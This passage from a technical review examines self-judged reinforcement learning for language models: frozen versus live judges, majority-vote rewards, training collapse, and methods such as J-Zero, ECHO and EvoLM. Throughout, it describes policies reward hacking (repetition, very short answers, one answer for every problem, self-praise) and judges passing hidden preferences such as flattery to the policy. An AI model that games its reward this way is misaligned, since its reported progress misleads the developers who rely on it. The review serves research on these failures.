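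Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. The difference between those built on Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training but remained after 77,000 preferences. With another dataset, the two became similar after roughly 100,000 preferences, but models built on Qwen still differed. A preference for love or freedom is not a flaw, and scores for single words may be a poor guide to scores for longer answers. Still, a frozen copy receives no preference data, so nothing would offset its leanings.

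Kim and Choi (2026) show in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge's preferences can reach a policy even through scores on unrelated text. The policy, a model with one or two billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model that had been made to love a certain animal, by an added instruction in half of the experiments and by fine-tuning in the other half. The reward was the probability the judge assigned to the list, not a verdict on its quality. In 17 of 46 experiments, the policy's own preferences shifted towards the judge's animal, compared with a second run whose judge loved a different one. In two of these experiments, the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, and the shift disappeared.

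The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and it seldom affected which animal the policy named. Twelve further experiments used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Six ended with a clear shift, but in two of those the policy moved away from the judge's preference. Judges from another family and larger judges produced no detectable shift, so a copy may be unusually good at passing on hidden preferences. However, Kim and Choi gave the judge a preference that the policy lacked. In self-judging, both start with the same preference, and the experiment doesn't show whether the judge's scores would then strengthen it.

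Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied amplification in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models traits such as flattery, hostility to humans or superstitious optimism, then trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs, without a judging step. When each new model started from the initial model and learned to imitate the last one's text, the traits usually persisted or faded. In one set of 270 trials, only 12 showed amplification.

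The results changed when training used DPO, with the latest model's answers preferred and the initial model's rejected. Traits such as optimism grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous round's weights, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the initial model.

These results fit the table. Imitation treats all of a model's answers alike, as a judge indifferent to the trait would, while the DPO pairs consistently favour answers with the trait. Self-judged training also continues from the previous weights, so a frozen copy that favours a trait could amplify it too. But Roe and colleagues chose the preferred answers by their origin, not by a model's verdict, so it remains unknown whether real frozen copies favour their own flaws.

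A developer can test for this before training. Kim and Choi suggest checking a judge's scores against a list of named dispositions and their opposites. To estimate δ directly, the developer could have the frozen copy score pairs of answers that differ only in how much they flatter, then compare the scores. The test can find only the flaws that someone thought to list.

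## Rewards that change along with the model

A developer who measures before training how a frozen copy scores flattery knows how it will score the same answers later. With a live judge, that measurement goes out of date because every update to the policy also changes the judge. Intrinsic rewards such as majority votes and confidence also change with the policy, and most of the evidence on rewards that change during training comes from experiments with them.

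### How a preference compounds

Suppose the policy gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the other. A *full update* means training until the policy reaches its target for the current reward and reference model. Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, relative to the reference model's odds, by exp(1/β). At β = 1, the first update raises the odds from 1.5 to 4.1, a probability of 80%. If the next full update uses the new policy as its reference, the odds are multiplied by the same factor again.

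| Reference model | Start | After 1 full update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy throughout | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Latest policy each time | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |

A live vote and a vote saved at the start give the same numbers in this table, because the majority answer never changes. The compounding comes from replacing the reference.

A reward that changes along with the model can also compound when the reference is fixed, if the reward is graded. Suppose each answer's reward is its share of the policy's answers, as in the basic reward of Wu and colleagues' method, and β is 0.5. If the rewards used the shares saved at the start, the majority answer's share would rise to 69% and stay there. If the shares are updated as the policy changes, the majority answer earns a larger reward as it becomes more common, so its share rises to 69%, then 76%, then 81%,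 and settles at 87%.

### A theorem about certainty

He and colleagues prove a general version of the second row. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that its probability, p, rises at every update. Under these assumptions, p converges to 1 geometrically, and the remaining probability, 1 − p, eventually shrinks by a factor of exp(−1/β) at each update.

This rate holds only for full updates. Real training takes one gradient step at a time, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and each step covers only part of the distance to the target. If each step covers a tenth of that distance and β is 1, the remaining probability eventually shrinks by about 6% per step, compared with 63% per full update.

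The conclusion doesn't follow from the stated assumptions either. A probability that goes from 60% to 70%, 75% and 77.5%, each time halving its distance to 80%, rises at every update and never gets past 80%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to its target. That is enough for convergence to certainty, but the appendix then bounds the shrinkage of 1 − p by a factor that is correct only in the limit. In the table, the first full update cuts the remaining probability from 40% to 20%, a factor of 0.49, where the appendix's formula gives 0.37. A valid bound uses the starting probability p₀:

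1 − p shrinks at least by the factor 1 − η · (α − 1)p₀ / (1 + (α − 1)p₀), with α = exp(1/β)

With this repair the theorem holds, but the guaranteed rate is slower. It still requires every update to use the latest policy as the reference. If the reference were fixed at the initial model, p would level off as in the first row. This matters less in practice because β is usually small. Shafayat and colleagues used 0.001, at which p can reach near certainty even with a fixed reference.

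The assumption that the majority answer is stable is more troublesome. If the policy favours an answer 60% to 40% and the trainer samples eight answers, breaking ties at random, the less common answer wins the vote 29% of the time. He and colleagues checked the assumption with 1,024 samples on four mathematics problems, training on each problem separately. The majority answer stayed the same on all four, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to about 99% within 50 updates. But ordinary training uses far fewer samples and many problems at once, so they did not test the conditions in which a majority is most likely to change.

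### Early gains, then decline

Rewards that change along with the model often work well at first. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for *self-certainty*, which measures how far its predictions for the next token are from a uniform distribution. After training on 7,500 mathematics problems, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% after training with ground-truth rewards. Its score on a programming test rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with ground-truth rewards did not improve that score.

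He et al. ran such training for longer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five intrinsic rewards, tuned each one separately, and tested the results on three sets of competition problems. When the reward came from majority votes, accuracy at first matched or exceeded what training on ground truth achieved, but then fell while the reward kept rising. With the other rewards, accuracy also rose early and then declined, though the policies failed in different ways.

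| Reward | What earns a high reward | How the policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty over the next token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |
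| Probability | High probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. If each token has probability 0.9, a ten-token answer has a total probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003, so rewarding total probability favors short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive, but the model can then raise its reward by padding an answer with text that is easy to predict, such as a phrase it has already written.

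Changing the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty or number of samples mostly changed when the decline came. In the most stable setting, He and colleagues still saw collapse after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. They conclude that collapse is inevitable, which goes beyond their data. In a comparison of models trained on majority votes, rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, while Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. The starting model evidently matters a great deal, and a run that hasn't collapsed may not have lasted long enough to do so.

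He et al. suggest choosing a model for ordinary reinforcement learning by how long it takes to collapse. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training on ground truth. The test requires labels, because He et al. define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match ground truth, although they describe the test as label-free.

**Training on single problems** shows what happens before the decline. In each of 25 runs, He and colleagues trained the model on one problem for 100 epochs, with average log-probability as the reward. They tracked its *greedy* answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most likely next token. That answer went from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more confident in an answer that was already right or already wrong.

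Training on problems whose highest-reward answers are mostly wrong can still improve answers to other problems. When the model trained on six such problems, its answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to correct. But the same two had improved when the model trained on them directly, so it was probably already close to answering them correctly.

**The number of problems** made the sharpest difference. In runs of 600 updates with majority-vote rewards, training always collapsed with 512 or more problems but never with 32 or 128. After 600 updates, the policy's KL divergence from the initial model was only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. He et al. infer that training on a small set mainly changes the model's behaviour on those problems. Shafayat et al. add that votes on a small set soon become unanimous, after which all the rewards in a group are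 equal and the updates stop.

### Confidence in wrong answers

A majority vote makes its worst errors when the policy is confident and wrong. In the Countdown group where the most common answer is 20, the vote gets seven of the eight rewards wrong, while the frozen judge gets one wrong. If training makes the policy always answer 20, the vote will get all eight wrong.

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied how such errors affect training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems with known answers, adding chosen kinds of errors to otherwise perfect rewards. More errors slowed learning and lowered the accuracy the model reached, and beyond some point training collapsed. For the same number of errors, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding rewards from correct ones. Tying the errors to the policy's own predictions strengthened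 its updates in both directions, which helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

These results favour a strict judge over a lenient one, whether or not the judge's weights change. They also suggest why a judge may be safer than a vote, since its verdict need not follow the policy's confidence. In actual self-rewarded training, Tan and colleagues measured how closely the rewards matched those that the policy's own votes would give. Majority voting matched perfectly, by definition. Rewards from a judge matched less closely overall, but could still match closely on wrong answers. Their category of judge-based rewards covers self-judging in general, not just frozen copies, but a frozen copy that shares the policy's misconceptions would produce the same pattern.

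One proposed remedy pools the votes of several policies trained side by side. It scored 6.2% higher than the best single-policy method and came within 3.6% of training on ground truth. The pooled reward still changes as the policies learn, so an error they all share could grow.

### One answer for every problem

In some runs, the policy ends up giving the same answer to nearly every problem. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes, using the same 17,000 problems as He's team. The model's accuracy on three other tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps. Later, the reward and the divergence from the initial model both jumped, and accuracy collapsed. The policy was writing what looked like random text, followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question.

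Answering "12" to every problem is an optimal policy for this reward, because every vote is then unanimous and every answer earns a 1. Keeping only the third of the problems on which the votes agreed most, which requires no labels, delayed this failure well beyond the point where it usually occurs.

The convergence theorem cannot explain this kind of collapse. It assumes that each problem keeps its initial majority answer, but a policy that answers "12" to everything must have changed its majority answer on most problems. Training on one problem must therefore affect the answers to others.

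Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that shared parameters do this. In Ding's model, every problem has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first answer to problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all problems, and λ sets how strongly v affects each one. Half the problems start out favouring each answer. With three votes per problem, the average push towards an answer with probability p is

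F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose the model gives each problem's favoured answer 62% of the time, and a chance fluctuation in v raises this to 69% for half of the problems and lowers it to 55% for the other half. The push is then 0.081 on the first half and 0.025 on the second, and the net effect increases v further. This bias grows while the model gives the favoured answers less than about 79% of the time, and shrinks above that level.

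Whether the bias grows enough to overturn any answers depends on the number of problems, N. Each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, but v receives a contribution from every problem, so with more problems the bias has longer to grow before the individual answers settle. By then it has grown by a factor of about

(F* / F₀)^(λ²N)

where F₀ is the initial push and F* = 0.096 is its maximum. With λ = 0.1 and a start at 62%, the factor is 1.7 for 100 problems and about 170 for 1,000. In Ding's simulations with these values, the switch from stability to collapse came at about 536 problems. Above it, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, as expected from giving one answer to everything.

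Ding also trained a small Transformer to compare the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. A version built so that no parameter could push all its answers in the same direction never collapsed, and adding such a parameter back made it collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. But predictions of collapse based on measurements of the untrained network were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and one network that should have been safe failed in 17 of 42 runs.

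Rewarding the network for balancing its answers stopped it from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers came to follow a pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model. The theory would explain why small training sets were safe in the experiments by He and colleagues, but nobody has measured the shared coupling in a model like theirs.

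### When the judge learns too

A judge that is updated along with the model can improve too. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* partly for this reason, objecting that a frozen reward model can't improve while the policy does. They trained Llama 2 70B for three rounds. In the first, the model learned to imitate ready-made examples. In each of the other two, the current model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them itself, then was trained by DPO to prefer its higher-scoring answers. The judge therefore changed only between rounds.

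The model improved at both following instructions and judging. The final version beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that also relies on a model as judge. However, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the approach performed poorly on mathematics. *J-Zero* (2026), which retrains the judge alongside the policy, raised the judge's accuracy on a standard test from 92.6% to 94.0%.

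Rentschler and Roberts directly compared live and frozen judges on school mathematics and found little difference in accuracy. They infer that reinforcement learning hardly changes how well the model judges.

That inference is weak, because accuracy in this experiment depended little on the judge. Replacing the frozen copy with models from other developers also made little difference at first, so the live judge's verdicts could have changed a lot without affecting the result.

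Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They trained models on safety questions for three rounds, following the method of Yuan and colleagues, and used GPT-5 to check both the answers and the judge's verdicts. With a live judge and ordinary data, the share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 86.6% to 90.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 88.6% to 45.4% and the judge's agreement with GPT-5 fell from 72% to 44%, so a live judge can evidently go wrong without outside interference.

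Zhu and colleagues flipped some of the correct verdicts for Llama-3.1-8B to separate the effect of bad verdicts from that of a changing judge. The live and frozen versions shared the first update. The table shows by how many points the share of good answers fell over the next two rounds.

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 after flipping | Live judge | Frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | 12.8 | 0.1 |
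| 17.0% | 48.8 | 6.0 |

In the milder case, the first update lowered the score by only about half a point, so nearly all the damage came from later updates. Bad verdicts changed the weights, the changed weights produced worse verdicts, and the model trained on those in the next round. This supports the hypothesis in *What Is Missing* (2026) that a fixed judge gives steadier training than one that changes with the model, even if the fixed judge is weaker.

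Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by the direction of the updates. The model uses the same weights to answer and to judge. As long as updates that improve the answers also improve the verdicts, both get better together, but sufficiently bad verdicts can produce updates that make judging worse. They prove this for a single update, not for a whole run. This explanation could also reconcile their result with that of Rentschler and Roberts, whose judge gave useful verdicts on easy problems in a short run. Freezing the judge would matter little under those conditions but a great deal once the verdicts become unreliable.

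### What freezing removes and what it leaves

Saving the majority votes before training removes the reward for giving one answer to everything. Shafayat and colleagues computed the votes once from the untrained model and used them as labels throughout, so a policy that answered "12" to every problem would earn a reward only where the saved label was 12. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was about as high as with votes recomputed during training.

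Saved labels also reverse the feedback in Ding's model. The push towards a saved label is p(1 − p), which weakens as the policy becomes more confident. In the earlier example, the push is 0.214 on the problems that the shared bias had raised to 69% and 0.248 on those it had lowered to 55%. The bias shrinks because the larger push works against it.

Training can still collapse under a fixed reward if the model keeps training on old answers. In one experiment, He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, fixed the rewards by majority vote, and trained on only those answers for 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three competition tests dropped to zero. Shafayat and colleagues also fixed the labels but let the policy write new answers as it trained, which probably explains their better outcome.

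Freezing the scorer made confidence rewards less reliable. Zhao and colleagues compared self-certainty computed by the current policy with self-certainty computed by a frozen copy of the initial model. The policy quickly learned to exploit the frozen scorer, while training with the live one remained stable. The result for majority votes was the opposite, probably because of what was frozen. A saved vote fixes the one final answer that earns a reward on each problem, whereas a frozen scorer assigns a reward to anything the policy writes, including text unlike anything the initial model would have produced. The policy can therefore keep searching throughout training for text that the scorer overrates.

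A frozen judge is a scorer of this kind. Its verdict on a given answer can't drift, and bad updates to the policy can't corrupt the judge, which is the protection that mattered in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. But if some writing habit gets a favorable verdict on every problem, it is rewarded across the whole training set, much as the shared bias is in Ding's model. Freezing the judge also doesn't correct errors it makes from the start.

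Freezing the judge also doesn't stop a preference from compounding if the developer updates the reference model. In the earlier flattery example, a judge that slightly favoured flattery raised the share of flattering answers from 20% to 40% at β = 0.05. If the developer then made the new policy the reference and trained again with the same frozen judge, the share would rise to 65%, and to 83% after another such round. It would stay at 40% only if the developer also froze the reference model.

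## The limit a frozen judge sets, and attempts to raise it

A frozen judge can't get worse or learn anything during training, while the policy changes with every update. The policy's answers may improve until the judge can't identify the better ones. The policy may also start making kinds of mistakes that the judge doesn't detect.

### How a fixed judge stops helping

Suppose a judge can detect whether an essay answers the question but not whether its evidence is sound. The judge is useful while some essays don't answer the question. Once they all do, they get the same score, and the judge can't reward the ones with better evidence.

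*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) expresses this as a difference between scores. If answer i has probability αᵢ within a group and the judge scores it Eᵢ, the group's expected score is Σ αᵢEᵢ. Moving a small amount of probability ε from answer j to answer i changes the expected score by

ε · (Eᵢ − Eⱼ)

so there is nothing to gain when the scores are equal. When finer scores are nearly equal, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, which GRPO scales up to full strength.

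Unfamiliar mistakes are a separate problem, and they appear even when the rewards are correct. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen3-4B as it learned from environment rewards to shop on a simulated website, do household tasks, run science experiments and search for answers. They collected failed attempts from early, middle and late in training, had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure, and mapped the descriptions by similarity. The common causes shifted substantially during training in shopping and search, but overlapped more in the household and science tasks. This evidence is rough because such maps can distort distances, but we would expect a policy to lose the mistakes that are easiest to correct first. A judge's false-positive rate before training may therefore be a poor guide to its rate later, even if the policy never learns to exploit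 the judge.

A developer can detect equal scores from the rewards alone, but needs reference answers to detect mistakes the judge doesn't recognize, because the judge accepts them as correct. Either problem could explain why RLSR's policy levelled off on the integration exam.

### The solver-verifier equations

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe self-training with two quantities. Uₛ is the average uncertainty of the answers the model writes, measured by their negative log-probability. Uᵥ is the same average for answers that the model selects from several attempts. Lower uncertainty stands for greater ability. Both quantities change at a rate that depends on the gap between them, G = Uₛ − Uᵥ:

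dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b)

dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b)

The coefficients α and β set how fast the answers and the selections improve. The constants k and b come from approximating the effect of the gap by a straight line. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap shrinks exponentially, at the rate k(α − β), until it reaches b/k. The solver's uncertainty ends at

Uₛ(∞) = Uₛ(0) − α/(α − β) · (G(0) − b/k)

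Sun and colleagues studied judges that change during training. To represent a judge whose level never changes, one can set β to zero, which gives

Uₛ(∞) = Uᵥ(0) + b/k

The policy approaches the level that the judge's selections had before training, and if b is positive it stops short by b/k.

Suppose Uₛ starts at 50, Uᵥ starts at 40 and b is zero. With β = 0, the policy ends at 40. If the selections improve half as fast as the answers, both end at 30, which doubles the policy's improvement from 10 to 20. If the selections get worse half as fast as the answers improve, both end at about 43. Sun and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that β is never negative, but the live judge in the smallest model that Zhu and colleagues trained did get worse.

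The paper gives two values for how much a larger initial gap lowers the final uncertainty, β/(α − β) in the main text and α/(α − β) in the appendix. The first holds if the gap is larger because the solver starts out worse, and the second if it is larger because the judge starts out better. For a frozen judge, β = 0, so the values become 0 and 1. A larger gap therefore raises a frozen judge's limit only if it comes from a better judge.

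Freezing the judge's weights doesn't guarantee that β is zero, however. Uᵥ describes the answers the judge picks from the policy's current output, and these can improve because the policy offers better ones. As in the earlier filtering example, a judge that makes random mistakes can keep raising accuracy every round. Only consistent mistakes produce the limit that β = 0 describes.

The equations also leave out reward hacking. In them, a positive gap always improves the policy, so the reward can't rise while quality falls. Measuring ability by uncertainty also hides the problem, because a policy that grows confident in wrong answers counts as improving. The selection rule picks the answer with the lowest uncertainty per token among those that pass the model's own check, so the gap would tend to be positive even if the judge gave random scores.

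Accuracy rose in the experiments, from 30% to 45% for Phi-4-mini on the MATH training problems. Uncertainty and accuracy usually moved in opposite directions, as intended, but for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH they were almost unrelated. Exponential curves fitted Phi-4-mini's uncertainty well over ten epochs, though such curves would fit many processes that level off. The experiments used supervised training on the selected answers and a live judge, so they didn't test the limit that a frozen judge sets.

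### Fixed judges against updated ones

*J-Zero* compares the two directly. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, the challenger, learns to write tasks that are difficult for a second copy, the solver. The solver trains on the judge's scores for its answers. The judge is a separate reward model already trained on preference data, so the results apply to self-judging only by analogy.

The updated judge learns from pairs of answers in which the way each answer was produced should indicate which is better. In half the pairs, the solver's answer ranks above the challenger's, because only the solver has been trained to answer well. In the other half, an answer assembled from separately solved subtasks ranks above one written in a single attempt. The judge's own scores don't affect the ranking, so its scoring mistakes don't enter its training data.

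| Judge | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| 8 billion parameters, frozen | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, updated | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| 3 billion parameters, frozen | 52.1 | 19.6 |
| 3 billion parameters, updated | 52.6 | 22.3 |

With the larger judge, the frozen version produced similar gains to the updated version for three iterations, but then its gains levelled off while the updated version's continued through all ten. Even so, the frozen judge delivered about 80% of the updated judge's improvement on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. The ten iterations contained only 150 solver updates. In the experiments with planted flaws, self-praise took about 460 updates or more to take hold, so this run is too short to show much about whether an updated judge resists exploitation.

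The table is also evidence that a frozen judge's size or general ability does not alone determine how far the policy can improve, because the smaller judge led to better open-ended answers than the larger one. How well a judge's preferences suit the task probably matters too, and the choice of policy certainly does. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in place of Qwen, the full method gained only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

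The order of the pairs was less certain than the design assumes. When Claude Opus 4.8 checked them, it agreed with 88% of the solver-over-challenger pairs at first and about 66% later. It agreed with only 21% of the subtask pairs in the first iteration and didn't agree with more than half until the fourth. Splitting up a task doesn't help a model that can't yet solve the parts. The judge still improved on an outside test, mostly on pairs where the better answer had the plainer style. Its accuracy on those pairs rose from 85% to 90%, which should reduce the reward for polished but wrong answers.

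**A critic that writes feedback.** ECHO, the method of Li, Jiang and colleagues, updates a critic, and the reward still comes from the environment. The policy attempts a task, the critic writes eight diagnoses of what went wrong, and the policy tries again with each one. The critic's reward depends on how much the score improves, from s₀ to s₁:

r = ln((1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁))

The critic receives a reward of 0.29 for a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, but only 0.05 for a rise from 0.10 to 0.15. This trains the critic to keep finding small flaws once the policy is doing well. The critic starts from the same base model as the policy, so the frozen version of the critic is much like a frozen copy of the policy. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

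| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Search | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

In the shopping task, the version with the frozen critic did well early, then slowed and fell behind. On science experiments, it ended more than ten points below training without a critic. Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest that outdated advice misleads the policy in complex tasks. But the frozen critic had never trained on these tasks, while the updated one learned from the environments' true scores. Freezing a critic halfway through training would separate the effect of outdated advice from that of lack of training.

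**Criteria that follow the policy.** DynamicRubric splits the judge into a generator and a frozen verifier. The generator reads the policy's eight answers to a question together and writes weighted yes/no criteria that distinguish them, and the verifier applies the criteria. After one round of training, the researchers trained the policy further with either the old generator or one updated on the policy's new answers. The updated generator led to larger gains on all four tests of open-ended writing, though its extra training could account for some of the advantage. A separate comparison gave both generators a second round of training, one on the original policy's answers and the other on the current policy's. The generator trained on current answers improved more, and the other sometimes got worse.

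### Better criteria for a judge that stays fixed

The part of the judge that applies the criteria may not need to improve. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy, Qwen3-8B, both to answer questions and to write criteria for judging the answers. A smaller frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B, applied the criteria. Training alternated between the two skills, with 50 steps on each. A set of criteria earned more reward the further it led the small judge to score the presumably better of two answers above the other. The policy wrote both answers in every pair. For example, its current answer counted as better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier.

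| Source of the reward | Average over 12 tests |
|---|---|
| Trained criteria, 1.7-billion-parameter judge | 69.3 |
| Criteria from the untrained Qwen3-8B, same judge | 67.5 |
| Criteria from GPT-4.1, same judge | 66.7 |
| Scores from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | 59.7 |

The reward model was the best at ranking answers on two standard tests but did worst as a source of training rewards. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, another report of the work, gives an average of 70.0 with a judge of only 0.6 billion parameters. Updating the criteria along with the policy gave 69.5, against 68.4 to 68.7 when the criteria writer was trained first and then kept fixed. Most of the benefit therefore did not require continual updates, at least in runs of about this length.

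DynamicRubric's results also suggest that the criteria matter more than the model that applies them. On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the better of two answers, an untrained criteria generator with an eight-billion-parameter verifier scored 33%. (Ties apparently count as failures, which would explain a score below 50%.) Using a 235-billion-parameter verifier instead raised the score to 40%, while training the generator and keeping the small verifier raised it to 55%.

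Small judges can do well here because the criteria contain much of the solution. The trained criteria in EvoLM often state the intermediate values that an answer should reach, so the judge only has to look for them. But this moves the limit to the model that writes the criteria. In the coat problem, a model with the policy's misconception would list £96 as the expected price, and even a perfect verifier would then reward the wrong answer. The reward also changes during training, although the judge's weights don't. If the policy starts praising itself, its later answers will contain more self-praise, and the method would treat criteria that favour self-praise as good because they separate later answers from earlier ones.

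Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, found stronger evidence that criteria need to change during training. Their judge, Qwen3.5-27B, kept its weights, but every five updates an automated designer could revise its criteria, its scoring rules and the way it combined scores, keeping a revision only if it worked better on recent answers. On role-play, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 60.9 to 65.7 with this method and fell to 59.9 with fixed criteria. It reached only 60.6 when the final version of the reward was used from the start, so the final criteria were evidently not better for every stage of training. On writing tasks the differences were small, with 57.0 for the changing reward and 56.3 for the final version used throughout.

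### Where new information can come from

A frozen copy can't hold more information about the correct answers than the initial model did. Some attempts to raise this limit add outside information, while others use computation to make better use of the information the model already has.

| Method | What it adds | Risk it brings back |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Exact calculation, or facts if the tool can look them up | The policy satisfies what the tool checks and neglects the rest |
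| Execution | Outcomes of running a program or acting in an environment | The policy exploits gaps in the tests |
| Decomposition | More computation for each answer | Badly solved parts produce wrong rankings |
| More judging time | More computation for each verdict | The judge repeats shared errors with more confidence |
| Periodic refresh | What the policy has learned, copied into the judge | The policy's new errors enter the judge and can compound |
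| A few true labels | Facts about correct answers | The judge stays unreliable on questions unlike the labelled ones |

**Tools and execution** help a judge most when they can settle the whole question. Simonds and colleagues suggest letting the judge run code, which would fully check an answer to a Countdown puzzle. Absolute Zero, a 2025 method described in *J-Zero*, has a model invent programming tasks and checks the solutions by running them. In an essay, a tool could check a date or a calculation but not the argument.

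More computation can improve a judge's verdicts without new facts. The comparative tests described earlier improved a frozen copy's verdicts this way, but about a third were still wrong, and more tests generated by the same weights may not correct those errors.

**Periodic refresh** replaces the frozen judge from time to time with a newer copy of the policy. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models for chemistry in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*. When the policy describes a molecule, a frozen copy reads the description, and the reward is the average log-probability the copy gives to the original molecule. Vague descriptions score poorly because they fit many molecules.

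After each phase, a frozen copy of the trained model replaces the old one and the two directions swap, so the policy now turns descriptions into molecules. On chemical reactions, performance kept improving in both directions over four rounds. Gains were less steady when the model generated one side of the data itself. The reward measures whether the copy can recover the input, not whether the policy's output is correct. A policy could earn it by copying the molecule into its description, so Kong and colleagues use a format check to prevent this.

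Freezing the judge within each phase keeps the reward steady during that phase, but errors can still pass to the next copy. Zhu and colleagues' live judge also changed only between rounds, and it still went wrong in their smallest model.

**Outside answers** help most when they are better than those the model can select itself. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the model's selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. On MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 solved 60% of the problems, final accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 solved 91%, but self-training alone brought both models to about 89%, and the outside answers made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy. Adding them early, late or evenly throughout training changed the result by at most about two points.

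Labels can also show a judge which direction is better. DynamicRubric rewards its generator for criteria that split a group of answers, and for each criterion this reward is proportional to

v(1 − v)

where v is the share of answers that pass. The reward is highest when half of them pass, but it would be the same if every "yes" became a "no" and the judge preferred the worse answers. The method therefore also tests the criteria on answers that come with a known ranking. Without these rankings, the generator's average accuracy at judging fell only from 58.1% to 56.9%, so it mostly knew already which direction was better. *EvoRubrics* (2026) uses human-written criteria as its anchor and also has a version without them. The judge in that version has nothing outside the loop to correct it if it starts to prefer the wrong answers.
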